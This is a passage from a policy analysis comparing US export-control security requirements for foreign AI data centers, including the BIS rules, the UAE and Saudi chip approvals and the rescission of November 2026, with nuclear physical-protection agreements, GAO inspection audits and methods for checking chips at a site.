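This resembles a 123 agreement mainly in that the supplier gives access to its technology in return for a promise between governments. Section 123 lists nine terms, including the guaranty of adequate physical security, but the Supplement lists none, so an arrangement could have qualified without mentioning physical security. The assurances BIS had suggested in 2024 addressed diversion more than theft. They might cover such matters as the host's export controls and the applicant's plan for controlling technology, according to Export Compliance Daily.

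The procedure was also lighter than for a 123 agreement, which goes before Congress. As of December 2024, BIS granted validated end-user status by a unanimous vote of a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce. That is a demanding test within the executive branch, but it approves a company and leaves diplomats to secure the host government's promise. Either government could rescind the arrangement, and the penalty would fall on the operators, who might lose their status.

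The duties could also lapse while the chips were still in place, because the general validated end-user rules released a company from conditions on items it had received once those items no longer needed a license. By contrast, the safeguards guaranty in a 123 agreement lasts as long as the material stays under the partner's control.

The Supplement as written left an odder gap in its treatment of weights, because the need for a promise from the host government depended on the operator's nationality and not on the sensitivity of what the site held. Suppose an American cloud company with universal status and a Saudi company with national status ran neighboring sites in Riyadh. The Saudi company would need an arrangement between the governments but could not store controlled weights. The American company could store them, and its status would require no promise from Saudi Arabia. BIS could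 set extra conditions before an operator entered a new country, and might have used that power to ask for such a promise. In contrast, American plutonium needs the host's guaranty no matter who runs the plant.

If an operator broke the rules, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it further chips or licenses, and apply other penalties under American law. Worldwide revocation is a serious threat to a company with dozens of sites, but it would not bring back chips already delivered.

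### Comparison with INFCIRC/225

The IAEA wrote INFCIRC/225 for states and their competent authorities, while the Supplement concerns what a company does.

| | Supplement No. 10 | INFCIRC/225, Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that want the status | The state, its regulator and its operators |
| Grading | One baseline for every site, with more rules for controlled weights | Three categories for theft and a separate scale for sabotage |
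| Who describes the attacker | Each operator, in its own threat analysis | The state |
| Response | 15 minutes, with no required strength | No fixed time, but a force suited to the threat |
| Tests | Attempts to get past the entrances | Exercises at least once a year for Category I |
| Computers | Hundreds of specific controls, plus limits on output | A general recommendation to protect important systems |
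| Staff | Exclusions for foreign ties; insider-threat program | Trustworthiness checks; constant surveillance in Category I areas |

The Supplement is far ahead of the nuclear recommendations on computer security. An assessor can go through the NIST catalog control by control, while a nuclear regulator has to interpret the recommendation that important systems be secure against cyber attack. The nuclear field may be able to learn from this approach. NTI's *Strengthening IAEA Recommendations* (2026) calls for the next edition to take account of advances in security practice outside the nuclear sector.

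The Supplement contains little on armed attack, largely because it is addressed to companies rather than host governments. In many countries a private company may not arm its guards, and no company anywhere can order the police to arrive in 15 minutes. A company can hire a security firm, but it can't guarantee that the police will come as well. If they don't, the company is in breach even though the host government has broken no commitment.

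Leaving the threat analysis to operators has a similar drawback. Under paragraph 14, operators assess the adversary's abilities, the site's weak points, the likelihood of an attack and its consequences. These are the right factors to assess, but a company rarely has the secret intelligence needed to judge an adversary's abilities, and it saves money if it assumes a weak attacker. Without a national design basis threat, two operators on the same street could have prepared for different attackers.

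Unlike the nuclear system, the direct approach lets the United States penalize a company that wants next year's chips without a dispute with the company's government. It also lets the United States assign a technical duty, such as the six-month rule, to the only people able to carry it out. An AI agreement should probably use both methods, making the operator responsible for computer controls and staff programs, and the host government responsible for police response, background checks and restraint by its own agencies.

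### Objections to cost and reach

Morrison Foerster reported that, before BIS published the rule, chip and AI executives argued that it would hold back development, and European Union officials feared that it would limit access to chips they needed. By mid-May 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had 67 comments on its public record. The executives and officials objected to the rule as a whole, and its quotas and worldwide license requirement gave them more to object to than its physical security requirements did.

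The list of countries explains the European complaint. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the trusted group. Poland, Portugal and Greece were left out despite being NATO allies, so their companies would have needed an arrangement between governments, like Saudi companies. The Trump administration took up this point in May 2025, when it argued in an announcement quoted by Kharon that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

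The Biden administration defended the standard as offering easier access in exchange for security. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) promised large groups of chips to companies and countries willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". For an operator that buys chips every few months, one thorough approval may well be less of a burden than a string of licenses. The largest American cloud companies would also have had a head start because they already run FedRAMP High services for the US government, while a new operator in Southeast Asia would have had to build the required security from nothing.

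Some of the most burdensome requirements might have had little to do with protecting a building. Paragraph 3 required operators to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from restricted countries, along with equipment on an American telecommunications blacklist that includes Huawei and ZTE. It also made foreign companies, including their parents and subsidiaries, follow American rules on investment abroad. Other paragraphs dealt with human rights and with the share of its computing power a company could keep in each country. Washington had reasons for all of these requirements, and the equipment ban, at least, arguably reduced the risk of hidden access. But a host country willing to promise better guards might still have refused to reorganize its telephone networks or its companies' trade with China. Nuclear suppliers keep such matters out of the physical security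 article of their agreements, so a partner has fewer reasons to reject it.

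## What security terms bind foreign data centers now

Nothing public has replaced the security requirements of January 2025. American rules still apply to data centers abroad, but the published ones cover who receives the chips and who uses the computing power. When American officials have wanted particular security measures at a foreign site, they seem to have put them in export licenses, which American law keeps confidential, or left them to contracts between companies. A drafter therefore has very little published precedent for physical security terms.

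### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS enforced that requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Companies had trouble telling which other parts of the rule still applied, because some of them restated older guidance.

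The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the confusion on November 19, 2026, by formally withdrawing the regulations behind the AI Diffusion Rule. The withdrawal abolished Data Center VEU status, and with it the only published American security standard for foreign data centers. The rule took effect immediately, but the agency accepts comments until January 19, 2027, so the wording could still change.

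The rule also ended BIS's control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. Developers no longer need a license under that control to put such a model in a foreign data center, so they now largely decide for themselves where to host it and how to protect it. Other export restrictions may still apply, for instance if the recipient is a prohibited company.

BIS kept the older "foreign direct product rule," which matters for any future agreement. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced accelerators, but the rule places them under American export law because their production depends on American technology. A covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026). The United States can therefore still set conditions on nearly all the hardware in an AI data center, although it has stopped publishing any about security.

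### A control on customers

The main new provision, Section 744.24 of the export regulations, is the license requirement for knowingly supplying data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies from the restricted countries. The purpose, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting what they may not buy. ("Super intelligence" is now the official American term for AI, under an executive order.)

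The threshold applies to the capacity those companies can use, whatever the size of the site. A data center with 5,000 H100s, or about 80 million TPP, needs no license under this section if it has no customers from the restricted countries. If it rents 600 chips to the subsidiary of a Chinese company, that customer gets about 9.6 million TPP, which is still below the threshold. If the same customer also uses 200 chips at a second site linked to the first, the total reaches 12.8 million, and the arrangement needs a license. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let companies export more than twice that much computing power without a license.

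Before they sell, suppliers must obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The restrictions can also apply to a customer with no Chinese owner. Holland & Knight gives the example of a customer outside China that rents computing power to train a model for a Chinese company.

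The duty also applies to whoever operates the hardware after the sale, even if they had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale found no exception for data centers that American companies run.

BIS's summary of the rule does not mention guards, alarms, response times or a computer security standard. Neither do the accounts by the National Law Review, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale, or Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), all of which describe the rule's duties in some detail. The rule therefore probably sets no general duty to protect the building, so an operator could keep the required customer records without securing the server hall.

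BIS decides license applications case by case, so it could attach security conditions to the licenses it grants. But a data center needs a license under Section 744.24 only if it serves customers from the restricted countries. A site that turns those customers away might never have to apply, even if it holds the weights of a closed frontier model, which foreign intelligence services want most.

### Penalties and legal authority

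Data centers that were already providing the restricted access when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat means little to an operator that already has all the chips it needs. The rule is also loosely drafted. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would give relief from.

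The rule also puts some pressure on host governments. Commerce plans to monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. These penalties could hurt a government far more than the loss of one company's license. But the host has not promised anything, unlike a partner in a 123 agreement, which knows its obligations. There is also no agreed test for whether a government tolerated evasion or merely failed to notice it.

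BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. It used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS has supported a Remote Access Security Act that would extend its power, and Congress has considered the bill but not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers the legal basis unclear, and a court might narrow the rule. A host government's promise would avoid this problem, because the host can regulate a business on its own territory without relying on American export law.

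When BIS reviews licenses for Malaysia and the other four countries newly covered because of suspected diversion, it considers the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and the country's cooperation on enforcement. The published factors do not mention physical security, though BIS could consider it under the first factor.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in those five countries without a license if the supplier files a monthly report. The report lists the parties, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. It would help an inspector count the chips later, but it does not cover how well the recipient guards them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according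 to The Vanguard USA.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has had more kinds of security arrangement than any other host. The earliest, which was mainly private, began in April 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose links to China had worried American officials. The two companies backed the deal with what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and compliance. Despite its name, the agreement places the duties on the companies, which have not published the text.

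Some of its terms are known from press reports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Reuters also reported that the options for protecting model weights included a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center with restricted physical access. The arbitration clause is a good idea because it spares Microsoft from suing a prominent Emirati company in the UAE's courts. The drawback is that Microsoft has to decide whether to penalize a business partner in which it owns shares, and a government worried about stolen weights may want to act sooner than an investor would.

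In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI and plans for the 5-gigawatt campus that the UAE has since begun to redesign. The UAE committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. As in the nuclear system, these commitments were made between governments. However, the governments seem to have published only descriptions of the framework, which include no physical security standard and no procedure for a site that falls short.

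On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish those requirements. Microsoft said that month that it had earned its earlier licenses for sites in the UAE by meeting strong cybersecurity and national security conditions, but it did not publish them either. These licenses may well contain real security terms, perhaps even strict ones, but another country negotiating with Washington cannot cite them, and an outside expert cannot judge whether they would stop a capable thief.

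In a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of more trusted countries. It also added Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations, which lists recipients in the UAE that can get advanced chips without a license.

| Approved recipient | Limits on the approval |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors |
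| G42 and Core42 | Expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI | Also covers their subsidiaries; no expiry date |

Neither Supplement No. 8 nor the rest of the rule contains a physical security condition, names a security standard or gives American officials a right to enter a site. BIS gives several reasons for trusting the UAE, including its military ties with the United States, its investment there and its export control system. An American export control officer is also stationed in the UAE and works with local authorities against diversion.

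The list also opens License Exception STA to the government agencies and the eight American companies. STA allows shipments of various military and dual-use goods without individual licenses, subject to conditions and record-keeping. Advanced chips reach the approved recipients by a separate route that needs no license, so the STA conditions do not apply to them. The Federal Register notice mentions one kind of security equipment, thermal imaging cameras, which the American companies may now import under STA for their data centers, but it does not require them to install any.

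Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS considers each applicant's ability to comply with export rules, its compliance record, and wider American interests. The new procedure doesn't require consulting the Defense and Energy Departments, which have the most experience guarding dangerous things and had a vote on Data Center VEU status.

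The expiry date gives Washington some leverage over G42 and Core42, but BIS tied it to the companies' nationality. They are supposed to become American companies by April 6, 2027, and must otherwise apply for approval to stay on the list. Moving their headquarters to the United States would bring them more fully under American law, but it would not change how their buildings are secured, and Emirati police would still respond to alarms.

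The July rule may have ended some existing security terms. Under a general provision of the export regulations, license conditions stop binding the exporter and the foreign recipient once the same goods could be shipped without a license. G42's chips seem to have qualified for license-free shipment from July 10, 2026. If the "rigorous" requirements of November 2025 existed only as license conditions, they may have lapsed for chips that G42 already held. The conditions on Microsoft's licenses for the UAE may have lapsed in the same way. A separate contract or side letter could have preserved these terms, but none is public. The private agreement of 2024 may now be more durable than the government's terms, since a contract does not end just because the export rules change.

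Under its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE must protect American nuclear material at a stated level, even when an American company is involved in running the plant, whereas the published rule for chips relies on the identity of the recipient. The chip rule came out four months after Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, but it does not address sabotage. BIS may have judged that Amazon and Microsoft did not need to be told how to protect their own servers. That is plausible for chip theft, but a company cannot provide air defense or discipline the host's intelligence service.

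BIS kept the arrangement in November. Holland & Knight reports that exports of advanced chips to the UAE still required a license, except those to approved recipients.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path, but the public rules do not show it on an approved list. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, started in May 2025. That November, the US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership. The White House said it would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. Descriptions of the partnership do not name a physical security standard.

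The Commerce Department approved chips for Humain and G42 in the same announcement, allowing each company up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents under the same unpublished security and reporting requirements. Humain's conditions probably still apply because Saudi Arabia remained in a country group for which BIS requires licenses, whereas G42's may not. An exemption from licensing removes the supplier's regular opportunity to set security terms.

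In its July 2026 nuclear agreement with the United States, Saudi Arabia publicly promised to guard American reactor fuel, though it does not have any yet. By contrast, the security terms for American chips remain confidential.

### Security procedures for chips in China

The clearest public reference to a recipient's security is in the rule on chip exports to China. When BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips in January 2026, it required applicants to show that the Chinese recipient had "sufficient security procedures". The phrase doesn't specify a standard or a type of attacker, so two applicants could offer very different arrangements and both call them sufficient.

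The neighboring conditions suggest what BIS intended. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must rigorously check its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. The exporter must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States. The rule also requires independent testing of the chips' performance, but not of the building's security.

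Strict physical security in China would protect American interests only in part. It could stop a smuggler from taking H200s to a sanctioned weapons laboratory, or a forbidden customer from logging in, but it could not keep the Chinese state away from chips inside China, because any guard who resisted would be breaking Chinese law. The condition is still somewhat useful because it makes the applicant describe the security arrangements before shipment and gives BIS a reason to refuse. But officials reviewing applications must decide what "sufficient" means without published guidance like INFCIRC/225.

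### A withdrawn plan and an export program

The draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 would have come closest to the nuclear approach, with inspections and security assurances between governments. Commerce never issued the text, so these details come from press accounts. The draft shows what officials were considering, but it has no legal force.

The plan would have required assurances between governments only for the very largest projects. The threshold was 200,000 chips, and G42 and Humain were each approved for 35,000, about a sixth of that. A GB300 uses roughly 2.5 kilowatts including cooling, so 200,000 of them would need about half a gigawatt, a tenth of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

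The American AI Exports Program could still be used to impose security terms. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government supports the ones it selects, for example with export financing. Each package must include measures for the security and cybersecurity of its AI models and systems, and the companies must comply with export controls.

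The order does not specify those measures or mention guards or inspections. Still, the program has an advantage over a license condition alone because it offers something in return. The Commerce Department could make a named security standard a condition of selection without the consent of Congress or a foreign government. A company that broke its commitments might lose the financing, which a bank or export agency can withhold in stages as construction proceeds. This would bind only the companies. Involving the host's police and courts would also require an agreement between the two governments.

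### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Not disclosed" means that a term may exist in a confidential document.

| Instrument | Party bound | Named physical security standard | Right of inspection | Sanction | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Chip suppliers; data center owners and operators | None reported | None reported; suppliers must obtain records of customer checks | Export penalties; loss of future chips; possible trade measures against host countries | Yes |
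| UAE rule of July 2026 | Suppliers and approved recipients | None | None | Export penalties; G42 and Core42 also face automatic expiry | Yes |
| US–UAE framework of May 2025 | Both governments | None in the published descriptions | None in the published descriptions | None announced | Descriptions only |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement of 2024 | The two companies | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Financial penalties through arbitration | No |
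| G42 approval of November 2025 | License holders and G42, if the conditions still apply | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; reporting required | Loss of the license; export penalties | Announcement only |
| Humain approval of November 2025 | License holders and Humain | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; reporting required | Loss of the license; export penalties | Announcement only |
| January 2026 rule on chips for China | Exporters, with conditions on Chinese recipients | None; "sufficient security procedures" | Testing of chips, not sites | Refusal of a license; export penalties | Yes |
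| Tiered plan withdrawn in March 2026 | Nobody | None reported | Proposed for medium-sized installations | None | No |
| American AI Exports Program | Companies in selected packages | None in the executive order | None in the executive order | Possible loss of government support | Yes, for the order |

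## How compliance is checked and failures corrected

The published arrangements for chips abroad give American officials no right to enter a data center. American nuclear agreements have almost the same gap, so since 1974 officials have asked partners for permission to visit. GAO has audited those visits several times, and its audits provide good evidence of what a supplier can learn when it needs permission to visit and what it can do about a site with weak security.

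### How a physical protection visit works

The Department of Energy leads most visits. Its teams include officials from the State Department and the NRC, along with specialists from the national laboratories. The Defense Department joined in 1988. According to GAO, the teams give priority to countries with Category I amounts of American plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and aim to return at least once every five years. A pending export or a poor result on the last visit can raise a country's priority.

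Once the host agrees, the team discusses the country's nuclear security rules with government officials. It then visits sites that use or store American material and compares their protection with INFCIRC/225. Most visits have been to research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium, although some hosts have also opened power plants and reprocessing plants. At the end the team briefs the host government, which decides whether the site's operator may attend. Energy Department officials did not say until February 2011 that they had begun to hand over their briefing slides.

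The host controls what the team sees, because the agreements provide for consultation but give no right of entry. The State Department told GAO that partners had granted every request for access, which suggests that the lack of this right did little harm. But a team that expects a refusal may not ask, and permission to visit a site may not include the room where the material is kept. At one research complex, GAO's auditors saw a new fence and an armed guard but could not enter the building that held the Category I material.

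Hosts had mixed opinions of the visits. Staff at one site described theirs as a "tour" that produced no written recommendations, while officials in another country said they had learned "quite a lot".

A team's recommendations are only advice, and American law gives the team no power to overrule a site supervisor who objects. At one site, the team asked for perimeter fences, sensors between them, cameras to check the alarms, and vehicle barriers, and the country installed them. At another country's research reactor in the early 2000s, the site supervisor objected that physical security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA guidelines were open to interpretation.

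Teams also have to decide which edition of the guidelines to apply. An NRC official told GAO in 2015 that the NRC expects partners to protect even old exports according to the edition NRC regulations currently cite, although some agreements name an older one.

### What the visits found

American teams made 55 visits from 1994 through 2010. Sites met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other 7 are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the records were missing. Sites passed on 49 percent of all visits, or 56 percent of those with a known result. These percentages do not measure how much American material was secure, since the teams chose sites based on how dangerous their material was and sometimes because of an earlier failure.

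GAO found that after 13 of the 21 failures, at least five years passed before a team returned. Officials replied that embassy staff and other American experts had sometimes confirmed the repairs in the meantime. Only two countries were visited every five years for as long as they held Category I amounts, while an estimated 21 other countries were not. Export records also pointed to 12 facilities that had received such amounts but had never been visited.

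Energy Department officials argued that the best measure of success was the absence of thefts since the 1970s, when someone stole two rods of low-enriched fuel from a foreign facility. This example does little to support their argument, because in 1990 officials judged the same facility to be well below the guidelines. GAO also objected that a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence when the supplier's accounts of its material are incomplete.

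The next audit, in 2015, found some improvement. Of 43 sites that teams assessed between April 2009 and March 2015, 32 (about three-quarters) met the guidelines on the first visit. The earlier figure counted visits instead of sites. The 2015 figures are also slightly unreliable, because the failures that GAO lists add up to 13 instead of 11.

The same audit identified 11 sites that no American team had visited for at least 20 years. Four held Category I amounts of American highly enriched uranium and seven held Category II amounts. Together the sites held 2,261 kilograms of fresh material and 1,327 kilograms of irradiated material. The Energy Department said that hosts had delayed or denied some visits for political reasons. GAO replied that it was unclear whether the department had asked to visit all of the sites. Because visits depend on the host's invitation, a site can go unchecked if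 the host refuses or the department doesn't ask.

### Good equipment, poor procedures

Even a site that has accepted American help may have weaker security than one would expect from its equipment. By August 2009, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had upgraded 18 foreign research reactors for about $8 million, or roughly $440,000 each. Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors then visited five reactors, in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Romania and Serbia. Four had finished their upgrades, and the fifth was still being upgraded.

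The finished sites had new motion detectors and fortified alarm stations with staff at all hours. The auditors still found weaknesses at four of the five reactors:

- Two had held no exercises between their own guards and the outside response force, and one of these had no formal plan for an attempted theft.
- One did not search visitors, and another did not search vehicles.
- One left the heavy covers off pools that held highly enriched uranium, and another had wooden entrance doors about an inch thick.
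- One had no effective accounts of its uranium fuel.
- One did not check the backgrounds of staff with access to nuclear material, and the government agency responsible for it had written no security regulations.

GAO acknowledges that five reactors are too few to represent the whole program. But most of these weaknesses involved what people did, while the program had spent its money mainly on equipment. A visitor checking only for cameras and sensors could easily have missed them. NNSA agreed with the auditors' recommendations to work on procedures and to encourage host countries to write the missing laws.

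Inspectors could easily make the same mistake at a data center, where the equipment is even more impressive. They would learn more from timing the guards' response to a test alarm than from touring the control room.

### The dispute over tracking and access

A supplier needs to know where its material is to plan its visits properly. In 1993, after Congress asked for an account of exported highly enriched uranium, American agencies verified the location of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, about 7 percent. By 2011 the United States was comparing its records with those of five partners each year, but only one provided figures for each facility. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, and the one for the whole European Atomic Energy Community was one page.

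IAEA safeguards do not fill this gap because inspectors count nuclear material without recording which supplier's conditions apply to it. The agency also keeps each state's inventory confidential unless the parties agree otherwise.

In 2011 GAO recommended comparing inventories with all partners every year and including a right of access in new agreements. The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC disagreed. They considered comprehensive tracking "impractical and unwarranted" and thought a right of access was unnecessary and could harm sensitive relationships. The Energy Department and the NRC also objected to the cost of tracking and warned that partners might demand the same access to American facilities. The State Department feared that stricter terms would cost American nuclear companies business.

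The warning about reciprocal access is the most persuasive of these objections, and GAO changed its recommendation to address it. The others have less support. The agencies had not analyzed the cost, and Australia, a large uranium exporter, already compared inventories with every partner each year and reported the results to its parliament. The United States had also recently negotiated a form of enhanced access with India. In 2015, the State Department told GAO that it had not acted because it did not believe partners would accept a right of access, though it had not tried to negotiate one.

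The table shows what later happened to the recommendations of 2011 and 2015, and to those in GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023).

| Audit | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Establish a baseline inventory and compare it with partners' records each year | Closed as implemented: the Energy Department completed a first inventory of highly enriched uranium in 2013 and had begun one for plutonium by 2017 |
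| 2011 | Obtain figures for each facility from partners that already compare inventories | Not implemented |
| 2011 | Visit Category I sites that no team had seen | Closed as implemented, as far as hosts allowed |
| 2011 | Seek a right of access in new agreements | Not implemented |
| 2011 | Keep one official database of American material abroad | Not implemented |
| 2011 | Set formal goals and a process for choosing sites | Implemented: a method with four criteria, dated September 2012 |
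| 2011 | Review regularly whether visits meet the goals | Closed as implemented in 2014 |
| 2011 | Congress: consider ordering a full inventory | Closed as implemented after the Energy Department's own work |
| 2011 | Congress: consider making access a legal condition of agreements | No action by September 2016 |
| 2015 | Rank foreign stocks for removal | Closed as implemented |
| 2015 | Visit Category I and II sites not seen for more than five years | Closed as implemented |
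| 2023 | NNSA and the Defense Department: document who does what in countries where both work (two recommendations) | Implemented: a joint memorandum in May 2023 |
| 2023 | National Security Council: give agencies guidance on carrying out its new strategy | Implemented: a presidential-level strategy in March 2023 |

GAO lists both recommendations from its 2015 audit as "implemented," but its explanation cites work the Energy Department had finished by September 2014, a year before the audit came out. The explanation therefore does not establish that anyone has since visited the 11 neglected sites.

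The 2023 audit reviewed 23 federal programs, focusing mostly on coordination among them. It also reported that officials and outside experts still saw inadequate physical security at some foreign facilities, and that poor relations with certain governments limited what the United States could do. Access still depended on diplomacy more than a decade after the first dispute.

### The IAEA's advisory missions

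A host country that would rather not receive American visitors can invite the IAEA instead. The agency's International Physical Protection Advisory Service sends a team of experts from several countries to compare the host's system with IAEA recommendations. It does so only at the host's request, and its advice is not binding. According to GAO, the service had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries by December 2010.

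IAEA review missions often lead to practical help. The agency had already reviewed fourteen of the research reactors that received American upgrades, and when a state cannot afford the recommended work, the agency may suggest that it apply to the American program. A host state may also accept an international team more easily than one from the supplier, because the supplier's companies might be selling it another reactor.

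A government with something to hide can avoid review by not inviting reviewers. A supplier also cannot count on seeing the findings, which are confidential unless the host shares them.

The IAEA has limited means to do more. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2019) notes that the agency's statute does not explicitly include security in its mission, and that member states disagree about how large a role it should have. The agency mostly answered requests as they arrived, without guidelines for prioritizing them, and relied heavily on voluntary contributions. Three of the report's five recommendations led to changes that GAO accepted. The other two, on stable funding and consistent reporting of the program's performance, were still open in November 2023.

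No international body offers a comparable service for AI data centers. A new body would probably have the same difficulty with funding and invitations unless its founders settled both at the start.

### What the United States does about a weak nuclear site

The usual first response is to advise the host and encourage it to make improvements. Wealthy countries are expected to pay for the improvements themselves. For others, the United States may pay for the design, the equipment and several years of maintenance, in return for a written assurance that the host will take over the cost later. Hosts sometimes share the expense, as the Czech government did when it contributed $800,000 to the work at one reactor.

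Even when the United States pays for security upgrades, the host country has to cooperate. One country took two years to accept American money, then delayed approving the design and the contractors, which held up the work by up to four years. Another refused repeated offers for nine years. GAO reported in 2009 that two more would not accept help until they had reached agreements with the United States on other nuclear matters. Even a well-established program can end abruptly. Russia cut back American involvement in December 2014, when NNSA had finished work on only 3 of 11 buildings. It gave no assurance that it would complete the rest to the same plan.

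Removing the material is the most complete remedy because the site no longer has to protect it. Removal also ended the nine-year refusal when the country gave up its highly enriched uranium. By 2011 an American program had returned more than 1,240 kilograms to the United States. But the host must agree to removal, and the United States must have somewhere to put the material. About 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms exported were not eligible for return, mainly because the United States had no approved way to dispose of that type of fuel. American officials considered this material adequately protected or still in use.

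Washington also has a legal right to demand material back in some cases, but as of 2011 it had never used it.

The export license gives the supplier its best leverage because the host wants something that the supplier has not yet delivered. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for American highly enriched uranium and a team then visited the site. NRC officials told GAO that some countries also paid for major improvements themselves to meet the NRC's licensing requirements.

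### Ways to check a data center

A chip supplier could use several kinds of checks, each of which would show something different. The table assumes that the site holds both advanced chips and closed model weights.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Readiness | What the host must concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Weak computer controls, poor records, untrained staff | Most copying of weights; changes between audits | In wide commercial use | Entry for a foreign assessor; a report to the supplier |
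| Counting chips by identifier | Missing or substituted chips | Copied weights; misuse of chips still in place | Serial numbers now; electronic checks on recent chips | Access to racks and inventory records |
| Monitored entrances | Removal of servers; unrecorded deliveries | Weights sent over a network; well-hidden drives | Cameras and seals now | Continuous images or records for an outsider |
| On-site inspection | Weak barriers, slow guards, ignored procedures | Copied weights; events before or after the visit | Inspectors exist, but usually not the right to enter | Entry, interviews and exercises, preferably at short notice |
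| BIS end-use check | Chips that are absent or in the wrong hands | Copied weights; usually the quality of guarding | In use | Permission for American officials to visit |
| Hardware that reports location | Chips moved to another country | Copied weights; forbidden customers; theft within the area | Early commercial software | Regular signals from the chips to an outside verifier |
| Hardware that detects tampering | Attempts to open or alter protected equipment | Copying through an authorized account | Mature for small devices, much less so for AI servers | Foreign-controlled devices in its data centers |

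Third-party audits are the easiest check to introduce, because large cloud companies already undergo them. The American standard of 2025 would have required an outside attestation every year. An assessor can test whether old passwords still work, whether former employees have lost their access, and whether anyone reads the network logs. But the operator usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may want to be hired again. The supplier could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping a list of approved firms and receiving the report directly.

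A commercial audit also has trouble testing the police response, because an exercise with the police needs the host government's agreement.

#### Counting chips

Serial numbers make chips easier to account for than uranium, but only if someone updates the records when chips break or move. Otherwise the supplier's records of its chips may eventually be as poor as its records of its uranium were in 1993.

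A serial number label is easy to copy and could be attached to an empty case, so a careful inspector would also test the chip itself. Recent Nvidia data center chips contain a secret key installed at manufacture. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

The inspector does not have to test every server. Suppose a site should have 5,000 H100s in 625 servers, and the operator has sold 40 servers and put empty cases in their places. If the inspector tests 45 servers at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is:

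*(585 ÷ 625) × (584 ÷ 624) × … × (541 ÷ 581) ≈ 0.05*

The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty case. At two minutes per server, the test would take an hour and a half. Small losses are much harder to find this way. To have the same chance of detecting a single missing server, the inspector would have to test 594 of the 625, which would take about 20 hours.

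The operator must not know in advance which servers the inspector will choose. It also should not have time to borrow genuine servers from another site, so a count announced three weeks ahead is worth much less than one announced a day ahead.

#### Entrances and inspections

Monitoring entrances would help detect theft between counts. IAEA safeguards inspectors use seals and cameras for a similar purpose, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. At a data center, cameras could watch the loading bay while seals covered doors that staff seldom use. It would then be hard to remove a truckload of servers unnoticed. Detecting a drive hidden in a coat pocket would require searches at the staff exit.

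Hosts may object more to permanent cameras than to occasional visits by inspectors, because the images could reveal guard routines or the identity of government customers. One compromise would be to store encrypted recordings at the site and let inspectors view them only during a visit, though this would delay the discovery of a theft.

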